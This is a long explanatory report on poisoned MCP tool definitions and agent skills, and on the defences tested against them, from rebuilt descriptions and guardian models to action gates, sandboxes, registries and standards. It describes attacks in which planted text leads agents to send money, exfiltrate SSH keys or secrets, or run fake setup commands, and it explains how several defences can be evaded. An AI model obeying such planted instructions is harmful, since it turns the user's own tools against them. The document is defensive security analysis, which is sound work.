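Most malicious MCP servers appear to be harmful from the first version anyone observes, based on Ox Security's 82% figure, reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Pinning and renewed approval don't protect against these servers because there is no harmless version to compare them with, and pinning would keep the malicious version in place.

However, the first version Ox observed may not have been the first one published. postmark-mcp turned malicious two days after it went online, so a researcher who first looked on the third day would have counted it as malicious from the start. A researcher could also make the opposite error with Deadbugz, which had malicious descriptions from the beginning, but a first look would have found harmless ones.

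The percentage also counts components rather than users. A tool that behaves well at first can gain users before it changes, so the other 18% may have caused more than 18% of the harm. The magazine gives no user numbers for either group.

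## Can an agent be built to withstand a poisoned definition?

Pinning and scanning miss some malicious definitions, so agents will sometimes load one. Researchers have tried rewriting the text before the model reads it, checking each call the model proposes, training models to disregard instructions from untrusted sources, and limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Several of these defences sharply reduced attack success rates in tests, but each fails to cover some attacks that people have already demonstrated or carried out.

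### Descriptions rebuilt from the tool's code

A tool's author can write anything in its description. Ye and colleagues built a system, TRUSTDESC, that discards the author's description and has a language model write a new one from the tool's code. The system finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, then collects the other code that function can reach. It strips out comments and promotional wording, because an attacker could plant text there too. A model describes what remains, and an agent tests the description by running the tool. The system deletes any claim that proves false.

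The last step is needed because models misread code. For one spreadsheet tool, the model wrote that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, so the system corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the rebuilt ones, averaged across the four models used to write them. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds to produce. The tool's user pays for each description once, but would need a new one if the code changed.

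The evidence on security is more limited. The researchers rebuilt the descriptions of seven published attack tools, including an adding tool and a fact-of-the-day tool like those from Invariant Labs. They read the new descriptions and found none of the planted instructions or misleading praise. They did not run the attacks on an agent, so they did not measure whether the new descriptions reduce attack success. When an attacker repeatedly altered a tool's code to influence its new description, agents chose the altered tool over the original 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend over 15 rounds.

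Removing the text may also leave part of an attack in place. A rebuilt description of the adding tool from the first Cursor experiment would not mention the user's keys, but it would probably still list the `sidenote` parameter that carried them, and agents often fill in parameters that a tool does not need.

TRUSTDESC makes the description match the code, which corrects false text but does nothing about harmful code. Ye and colleagues assume the code is harmless and leave malware to other tools. An accurate description of postmark-mcp might have mentioned the hidden recipient, but an agent could still have used the tool.

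The system also needs to read the code, which rules out most remote servers. The researchers picked 20 servers at random and dropped eight because they were remote or required a paid account. With skills, the text of SKILL.md is often the whole product, so there is no code from which to rebuild it.

### Isolated planning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, leave the descriptions as they are and try to stop one tool's description from affecting how the agent uses another. Their system, Tool-Guard, keeps two lists of tools, and every tool starts on the first. When the agent proposes a call, a language model checks whether the tool is relevant to the user's task and whether the arguments come from a known source. If either check fails, Tool-Guard blocks the call, moves that tool to the second list and has the agent plan again, once for each list.

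In the paper's example, an attacker poisons the description of a tool that reports a bank balance. The added text presents a $100 transfer to the attacker as a security step that has to come first. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the balance and then pay a $900 bill, and gives the supplier's account number.

| Stage | What the model reads | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | The request and every tool description | It proposes sending $100 to the attacker |
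| Relevance check | The request, the approved steps so far, and the transfer tool's name and description | The call passes, because paying a bill requires a transfer |
| Source check | The request, earlier results and the call's arguments | The call fails, because the amount and the account number appear in neither the request nor the results |
| Second plan, transfer tool only | The request and the transfer tool's description | The planted text is out of view |
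| Second plan, remaining tools | The request and the other descriptions | The planted text is in view, but the model has no transfer tool to use |

If the user had asked only for the balance, the relevance check would probably have stopped the transfer. Tool-Guard doesn't treat the transfer tool as malicious, and the agent can still use it to pay the bill. If both plans produce a usable call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random, so it might propose paying the bill before checking the balance.

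Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work, and poisoned about 40% of the tools. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 43.30% to 2.06%. Without an attack, the agent completed 72.16% of tasks, down from 76.29%. Some failures were false alarms, such as when the checks blocked a request to summarize an article and send it to a colleague. In tests of overhead on GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long.

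The checks account for the fall in attack success, since the rate was also 2.06% with the checks alone. But in that setup the agent completed only 55.67% of tasks without an attack and 26.80% under attack. Replanning with separate lists after a blocked call lets the agent find a legitimate way to continue.

The isolation may also have been weaker in the tests than in the paper's design. The algorithm queries the model separately for each list, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes both lists and tells the model to choose from one. If the researchers used that prompt, the model could still see the poisoned text when it made the second plan.

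The attacker's account number in the published example contains the word "evil", and the source check's instructions list attacker-like account names as a warning sign. An ordinary-looking account number would be a harder test. The models tested are also old, with none newer than the Gemini 2.5 family.

The two checks miss some attacks. The source check accepts any value that appears in an earlier tool result, so it would also accept a false account number from a malicious tool. The relevance check uses the description of the tool it is checking, so a poisoned tool has some influence over its own approval. Neither check examines what a tool's code does after the call.

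### Training models to ignore strangers' instructions

Developers can also train the model itself. One common approach is to teach it an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source, so that it follows the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool responses.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on their own mistakes. They inserted malicious instructions into the tool results in recordings of agents completing tasks, then had the small model propose its next actions, some of which obeyed the attacker. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained why the correct action was better, and they trained the small model to produce both the explanation and the correct action.

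After training, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo fell from 16.97% to 1.05%, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack also fell, from 60.82% to 51.55%. Llama 3.1 8B improved on both measures, with attack success falling from 7.59% to 1.26% and completed tasks rising from 27.84% to 37.11%. The protection depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the trained Qwen model obeyed injected instructions 14.33% of the time. On another benchmark, an attacker that learned from repeated attempts reached a 17.0% success rate against the trained Qwen model.

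These results don't show that the models would resist a poisoned tool description. Wang and colleagues put malicious instructions only in tool results. In their training data, they left the starting context unaltered, including the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. A model trained this way could learn to distrust tool results but still trust tool descriptions. GPT-5 behaved like this in MCP Security Bench, although the cause is unknown.

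Adding poisoned descriptions to the training data would not be enough to protect an agent, because descriptions and skills are useful only if the model follows them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes both among the sources of instructions an agent should follow. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the skill format does not separate instructions from data.

A ranking helps only when instructions conflict. If the user says not to upload anything and a skill requires an upload, the model can follow the user. But in pptx_skill, the false backup step doesn't conflict with a request to edit slides. The model has to judge whether the user would want the backup, and that can depend on who owns the server that receives the file. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in the July 2026 test show that a model can sometimes make this judgment about tool descriptions, but they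 don't show how Anthropic trained it to do so.

### Cleaning a skill before the agent reads it

Another model can try to separate the useful instructions from the harmful ones. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "guardian" model placed between the agent and its skills. In the static version, the guardian rewrites each skill before the agent starts work. In the dynamic version, it returns a cleaned copy when the agent requests a skill file.

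They tested both versions on 139 combinations of a task and a planted instruction from Skill-Inject, and counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry out the planted instruction. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| General security policy in the system prompt | 26.6% | 81.0% |
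| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Dynamic guardian | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Static guardian | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The exact warning helped less than the guardian, even though no real defender could write it without knowing the attack in advance. Fujinuma and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a warned agent still reads the planted text, while the guardian can remove it before the agent sees it.

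The guardian also reduced attack success on two other models, but they completed fewer tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the static version cut attack success from 52.5% to 5.0%, while task completion fell from 88.0% to 81.0%. Rewriting can also remove useful material, and the skill for PowerPoint files lost about half its text. The dynamic version avoids rewriting the stored files but adds a delay whenever the agent consults a skill.

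The guardian is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. When the researchers reworded the planted instructions, both versions of the guardian let more attacks through, though far fewer than succeeded without one. The guardian also isn't given the user's task, which makes a plausible but unwanted step hard to recognize.

### Rules on consequences

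A program can also ignore the definition and check only the action the agent is about to take. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a gate called OATS, which their company sells. Before a command runs, OATS sorts it into one of 33 classes, such as writing documentation, reading credentials or running code fetched from the internet. If a command fits several classes, OATS uses the most severe. The gate never reads SKILL.md, so a reassuring explanation there doesn't affect how it classifies the command.

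The gate holds an unfamiliar kind of action on a resource until a person approves it. After enough approvals in a row, the gate lets the agent take that kind of action on that resource without asking. Thirteen classes of action always need approval, including deleting data and running downloaded code.

Taneja and Weber tested the gate with Claude Sonnet 5, using skills that all of ClawHub's scanners had rated clean but whose instructions included an action from one of those thirteen classes. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of 53 skills, and the gate stopped it every time. With only 23 cases, the gate's true success rate could be as low as 85%.

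This result measures how well the gate enforces a policy, not how well it stops attacks. The skills were apparently harmless, and most of the actions the gate stopped were ordinary software installations. Taneja and Weber chose not to test the gate on malicious skills, and they report no figure for completed tasks. The gate added a small delay of 67.6 milliseconds per call, but it interrupted the user 3.2 times per skill. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have reduced the interruptions to 0.5 per skill.

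The test supports judging actions as they happen. In a separate run with 39 skills, only 2 of the agent's 144 commands appeared word for word in the skill's instructions, and 34.7% belonged to a class absent from the code in those instructions. These were all ordinary shell commands, however, so the agent's improvisation led to nothing more dangerous than the skill had described.

The paper is unusually open about the product's faults. One heading describes nine defects as "found and fixed", but according to the text one is still unfixed. The gate can mistake dangerous text that an agent is writing into a file for a command it is running. Earlier versions let unrecognized commands through without classifying them, and the measurement scripts silently dropped errors. An earlier run recorded only 4 forbidden attempts in 54 skills, because the agent could not execute commands and rarely got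 as far as installing anything.

The gate's design has other limits. It runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with shell access could change the settings that turn the gate on. When the researchers rewrote commands to do the same thing in a different form, the gate recognized an average of only 52% across the rewriting techniques. It also can't block harm that involves no forbidden action. The paper's examples include a skill that sends messages to an address fixed in its text. Money-radar's biased advice would probably also pass, since fetching a product list is an ordinary action.

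### Least privilege, sandboxes and confirmation

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that only adds numbers could not open files. Deciding what each task needs is difficult. A person who writes the access rules in advance can't foresee every request, and a model that writes them for each request may read the poisoned text.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls with rules that a model generates. They wrote their poisoned descriptions partly to mislead that model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 31.96% to 19.59%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 73.20% to 43.30%. These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, and better rules might interfere less with ordinary tasks.

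Hiding the tools that seemed irrelevant to the request worked better. It reduced the attack success rate from 42.27% to 10.31% and used about half as many tokens, but it also lowered the task completion rate from 78.35% to 69.07%. An agent that has to send an email still needs an email tool, and a poisoned description can still redirect the message. Preventing that would require a rule about recipients as well as tools.

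A sandbox limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but doesn't make the agent less likely to obey injected instructions. If the user's SSH keys are outside the sandbox, neither the agent nor a script inside can read them. However, the sandbox must contain whatever the agent needs for the job, and the script in pptx_skill stole the presentation the agent was editing by uploading it. Blocking internet access would stop that upload, but would also break skills that depend on online services.

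The boundary can have gaps too. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the hooks and servers that a plugin starts. In NVIDIA's test, the agent used a pull request to carry a planted change out of an isolated environment. Restrictions can also change what an agent tries. When one installation failed in Taneja and Weber's container, the agent downloaded code from the internet and ran it.

User confirmation lets a person refuse a call that the model would have made. It works only if the person sees the relevant details and reads them. Cursor's dialog hid the stolen key, and a plugin's hook can run without showing one. According to Taneja and Weber, OpenClaw acknowledges that users switch to unattended mode once prompts arrive faster than they can read them.

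A gate could ask less often as an agent builds up a good record, but a short record proves little. If an action goes wrong with probability *p* each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance of *N* good results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest failure rate that *N* good results can't rule out with 95% confidence is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Ten approvals in a row are only enough to rule out a failure rate above 25.9% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 in a row. Because one rejection resets the count, an agent that fails 5% of the time would need 392 reviews on average to get there. Taneja and Weber use this calculation to argue against a threshold of ten, which is still their product's default. They add that a good record under supervision may reflect the reviewer's care, which disappears once the agent works unattended.

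### Which condition each defence removes

According to Willison, a leak requires untrusted instructions, private data and a way to send the data out. The defences remove different parts of this combination. The last two columns show what their published designs imply for attacks they may not have been tested against.

| Defence | Condition it removes or weakens | Would probably stop | Would probably miss |
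|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt descriptions | Untrusted instructions in tool descriptions | The fact-of-the-day tool used against WhatsApp | Planted text in a skill |
| Isolated planning | The influence of one tool's description on calls to another | The redirected email in Cursor | A false value returned by a tool |
| Training | The model's obedience to untrusted instructions | Crude instructions in a tool's result | A plausible step in a skill |
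| Guardian model | Untrusted instructions in skills | An instruction unrelated to the skill's purpose | A backup step that looks legitimate |
| Rules on consequences | The freedom to take certain actions unattended | An agent running ClawHavoc's setup command | The same command pasted into Terminal by the user |
| Least privilege | Private data and tools that the task does not need | The theft of SSH keys by the adding tool | Misuse of a tool that the task needs |
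| Sandbox | Private data outside the sandbox, and sometimes the way out | A script that searches the computer for keys | Theft of the file the agent is working on, if the network is open |
| Confirmation | Actions without the user's consent | A harmful call that the dialog shows in full | A plugin's hook |

Readers can't use the measured reductions to rank these defences, because the researchers used different models and attacks. Multiplying the rates wouldn't reliably predict how a combination would perform either, since an attack that gets past one language model may also get past another. Combining defences that work in different ways is more promising. A sandbox still limits what a script can do after the model has been fooled, and a guardian can remove planted text that would lead the agent to misuse access the sandbox has to allow.

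Postmark-mcp would probably get past all eight. Every argument in the agent's call was correct, and the hidden copy went out through the same email service that the task needed to send the message. Someone would have had to find the added line of code before the agent used the tool.

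## Who should check shared definitions before they are installed?

The marketplace, the company that makes the agent or the developer installing the package could have been responsible for reading postmark-mcp's code. All three now do some checking, but the published rules leave much of it to someone else.

### What marketplaces check

ClawHub began scanning every published skill in early 2026, after ClawHavoc. OpenClaw explains that ClawHub packs a skill's files into an archive, computes the archive's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of that exact archive, ClawHub uploads it. Code Insight, a tool built on Google's Gemini, then reads SKILL.md and any scripts it refers to. ClawHub approves skills that Code Insight rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day, so it can block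 a skill that passed at first.

Scanning is automatic, though publishers can ask OpenClaw to review a flag they think is wrong. OpenClaw tells users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe, because planted instructions in ordinary language may not match any known malware. It also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly as its lead security adviser. He had shown how easily someone could inflate ClawHub's download counts.

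ClawHub later added its own scanner, ClawScan, and announced a partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June. But Unit 42 reports that the automated audit had rated one of the two fake TradingView assistants "Pass" and given the other no verdict. Both contained the same kind of fake setup step as hundreds of ClawHavoc skills. The server behind ClawHavoc was still active more than three months after researchers exposed it.

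Skills.sh shows results from three outside scanners, and at least one trojan passed all three. Removal after a report is also unreliable. The fake "clawhub" skill reappeared under a new name on the day ClawHub deleted it, and omnicogg was still available about two months after JFrog exposed it.

The official registry for MCP servers checks the publisher's identity but not the code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that a server's name must begin with a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they control. If postmark-mcp had been listed there, its name would have begun with the developer's own account or domain, not Postmark's. This makes impersonation harder, but a criminal can still publish under their own account.

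The registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm, which host the code, and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware "regardless of intentions", so they don't have to judge motive, which made skills hard for researchers to classify. They also remove spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They have little capacity for moderation and advise users to assume almost no moderation. When they remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted and leave it readable, so a marketplace that has copied the entry must remove its own copy.

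### What ClawHub's growth did to oversight

Human review is hard to sustain when a registry grows quickly. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in the 91 days to 22 June 2026, a net increase of about 350 a day. At ten minutes per skill, checking the additions would have taken about 58 hours of work every day. This estimate excludes new versions of existing skills, and 41.32% of listings had more than one version. By mid-July the net increase had slowed to about 130 a day, but the skills added in the spring were still listed.

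Users did not make up for the lack of checks. Only 1.72% of the skills had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. Yet Xiong and Zhang found signs that 85.06% of the skills they could read had at least one sensitive ability, most often running shell commands or using the network. They searched for patterns such as web addresses and blocks of shell code, so the figure indicates how many skills may be worth checking, not how many are dangerous.

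Only 450 of the 153,986 signs found came from settings that a skill declared in its header. OpenClaw advises users to review the permissions a skill requests, but most skills apparently don't list any, so users have to infer what those skills can do from their text.

Popularity can't replace a review either. Among skills created before the study's March cutoff, those that had disappeared by mid-July tended to have more downloads than those that remained. Among all the skills listed in June, those that disappeared tended to have fewer. These results show that a trust score based on downloads could become wrong within months. They don't show that popular skills are safer or riskier, because Xiong and Zhang don't know why each listing disappeared.

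ClawHub also became harder for outsiders to inspect during the study, when its public repository of skill files became inaccessible and the site stopped providing the text of comments. Outside researchers had found much of the malware on ClawHub, so more of it could go undiscovered without this access.

Xiong and Zhang propose that registries show which version of a skill was reviewed, when, and whether by a person or a program. A file the scanner can't read should count as unknown rather than clean. Once someone has tested how accurate they are, signs of sensitive abilities should decide which skills a person reviews first, but they should not lead to automatic blocking. No registry is known to have tried the full scheme, so its effect on attacks is a guess.

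### What the standards require

Technical standards use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that developers may ignore if they have a good reason. Much of the protection against poisoned definitions is either recommended with SHOULD or not covered by the standards.

| Standard | Requirement | Left to advice or to others |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Clients treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Showing the user a call's inputs, asking for confirmation, deciding which servers to trust |
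| MCP rule for one-click installation | Clients show the whole command and get approval before running it | Sandboxing, signatures, judging whether the program is safe |
| Official MCP registry | Publishers prove control of an account or domain | Security scanning |
| Agent Plugins 1.0 | Clients reject package files that lie outside the plugin's folder | Installation, permissions, sandboxing, proof of origin |

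Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that if a tool has no annotations about its behavior, a client should assume the tool can change or destroy data and reach outside systems. A dishonest author therefore gains from a false annotation only if the client relies on it.

The rules for calls are weaker. In the first Cursor experiment, a dialog that displayed every input would have revealed the stolen SSH key. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing inputs to the user to avoid exfiltration, but doesn't require it. The protocol's overview uses stricter wording, but says the protocol can't enforce its principles. It says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that descriptions of a tool's behavior should be considered untrusted unless the server is trusted. Both "must" and "should" are in lower case, however, and the page gives them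 their formal meaning only in capitals. None of the July changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) affects how far clients should trust a description.

The rule for one-click installation is firmer. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, argued that an attacker could hide a harmful command behind an install link. His proposal, which is now final, requires a client that offers one-click setup of a local server to show the exact, full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. This would expose a command that downloads and runs an unknown script. It would do less against postmark-mcp, whose start command would have shown an ordinary-looking package name but not the hidden recipient.

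Agent Plugins 1.0, published in 2026, is a shared format for plugins that hold skills and MCP servers. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI maintain it, and Google joined them in August. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch. API Evangelist notes that Anthropic was on neither the steering committee nor the list of compatible clients.

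The format's security rules mostly concern files. The client must reject any package path that leads outside the plugin's folder, so a package can't, for example, use a link to pass off the user's SSH key as one of its own documents. But the Agent Plugins specification states that this doesn't sandbox the programs a plugin starts, so a bundled server could still open the key. The author field is optional, and a client checks only that its entries are text, so the field doesn't establish who made the plugin. A stranger could enter a famous company's name.

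The shared format does not cover hooks or subagent definitions. A plugin can include them in a folder for one client, and other clients ignore that folder. A hostile hook written for one agent should therefore do nothing in another, although the plugin's skills would still load.

Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend the decision to leave out permissions, sandboxing and checks of origin. They argue that one rule would not suit a code editor, a command-line tool and a company's managed platform, because each has different obligations to its users. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise assigns decisions about what to install, trust and run to publishers, systems for proving origin, and each client's policy.

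### The case for marketplaces as gatekeepers

A marketplace can check a definition once for everyone who might install it, and removing a bad one protects every later visitor. It can also see patterns that no single user could, such as the two accounts that uploaded 90% of the malicious packages in Antiy's count. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues that a curated registry could also read a server's code and confirm that a tool labeled read-only changes nothing, which would let clients rely on the annotation. Stacklok is a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, but its proposal addresses a real weakness, since a client can't verify such a claim from the tool's text.

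Experience with package registries supports both sides. Researchers caught the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages much sooner than the altered skills, probably in part because PyPI hosts every new release. However, Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which malware detectors for package repositories raised too many false alarms for administrators, who wanted almost none. ClawHub limits the harm from false alarms by only warning users about suspicious skills. But it had rated more than a third of its skills suspicious in Koc and colleagues' study, and users may learn to ignore such a common warning.

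A curated registry can have fewer false alarms because people examine each entry, but it will list far fewer definitions. Reviewers also can't guarantee that code on a publisher's own server will stay the same after they inspect it.

### The case for safe defaults in the agent

The agent's maker controls the one program that handles every definition. No marketplace scan would have covered the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. For this reason, Delimarsky's rule makes clients responsible. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs when he proposed it. He accepts that some users will approve a malicious command anyway.

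Agent makers and some security researchers disagree about where the duty to check shared definitions ends. Kapner's guide for Red Hat describes a dispute over Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project and passed them to the model through the trusted channel for hooks. Pluto Security found that anyone who could add a file to a repository could therefore steer the agent of a Hookify user who opened that repository. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five planted files, written as ordinary project conventions, led the model to leak environment variables and local secrets, and the model flagged none of them as an injection.

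Anthropic closed the report as working as designed. According to Kapner, the company treats the dialog that asks whether to trust a folder as the boundary, and it considers instructions inside a trusted folder trusted too. That is consistent with how it fixed the flaws Check Point reported, which let a repository's settings take effect before the user had agreed. OpenAI also declined to change Codex after NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, but its reason was that the attacker already had a compromised dependency.

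Anthropic's boundary is clear, but it relies heavily on one click. A person who clicks to trust a folder so they can edit its code has probably not considered that a separately installed plugin will give the model more of the folder's text, through a channel the model treats as more authoritative. Hookify itself contained no attack, so a marketplace reviewer looking for malicious plugins would have had no reason to reject it. Only a change to the plugin or the client could have fixed the problem.

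A client's default settings can limit harm without determining what a piece of text is for. The client can refuse to run anything before the user consents, show every argument in full, and ask again when an approved definition changes. Plugin authors can also reduce the damage, and OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises them to request only the access they need and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. A malicious author will ignore that advice, so the client has to enforce the limits.

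### The case for review by the person who installs

Kapner thinks no automated check can settle whether an instruction belongs in a skill, because the answer depends on the skill's purpose. In his example, an attacker adds a paragraph to a skill that checks a project's configuration. The paragraph has the agent read the user's cloud credentials and send them to a web service, supposedly to choose the right settings. It reads like the rest of the file, but a reader can catch it by asking why checking a configuration would require cloud credentials.

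He suggests looking for instructions that go beyond the task, send data out, claim priority over the user's request, or appear where people tend to skim, such as setup notes and examples. Legitimate skills contain many of these too, so the reader must judge whether the skill's purpose justifies them. Unit 42 recommends auditing a package's source files line by line and confirming who published it.

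Reading definitions before installing them is reasonable for someone who installs a few and gives them access to important accounts, but it is a poor way to protect a whole marketplace. ClawHub had recorded over 62 million downloads by June, and even if many were repeats or automated, few people can have read the files first. Agent makers should therefore take more responsibility than they do now, since their defaults also protect people who read nothing.

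### Checks before installing

The following checks come from how the attacks and demonstrations worked, not from trials with users.

| Check | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the definition through a link on the project's own website | The cloned Paperclip skills and the fake "clawhub" tool | The malicious package that elementary-data's own release system signed |
| Refuse any setup step that involves pasting a command or running an unknown program | Most ClawHavoc skills | The Polymarket skills with hidden code |
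| Read the raw instructions and ask why the task needs each file, key or web address | Clawsights, money-radar and the adding tool | The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp |
| Read the hooks and scripts | PromptArmor's plugin and the backup script in pptx_skill | Code on a remote server |
| Install a fixed version and read the changes before updating | The change to postmark-mcp, for anyone who already had a harmless version | A definition that was malicious from the start |
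| Give the agent only the files and accounts it needs | The theft of SSH keys in Cursor | Theft of the document the agent is editing |
| Compare the agent's network connections with the documentation | The upload by pptx_skill | The hidden copies from postmark-mcp, which used the expected email service |

A malicious verdict from a scanner is a good reason not to install a definition, but a clean result is only weak evidence that it is safe, and a high download count is weaker still. A single skill is preferable to a plugin when it is enough for the job, because a plugin can also install hooks and servers. When a plugin is necessary, Kapner recommends installing a tagged release instead of the current main branch. Tags help only if the maintainer prevents anyone from moving them to different code.

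Kapner also suggests spending five minutes checking the repository for signs of a careful maintainer, such as reviewed changes, tagged releases and a security contact. He acknowledges that a determined attacker can fake all of these. The Paperclip clone would also have inherited any security policy in the project it copied. If there is time to check only two things, he would read the hook that runs at startup and the skill files, both of which are usually short.
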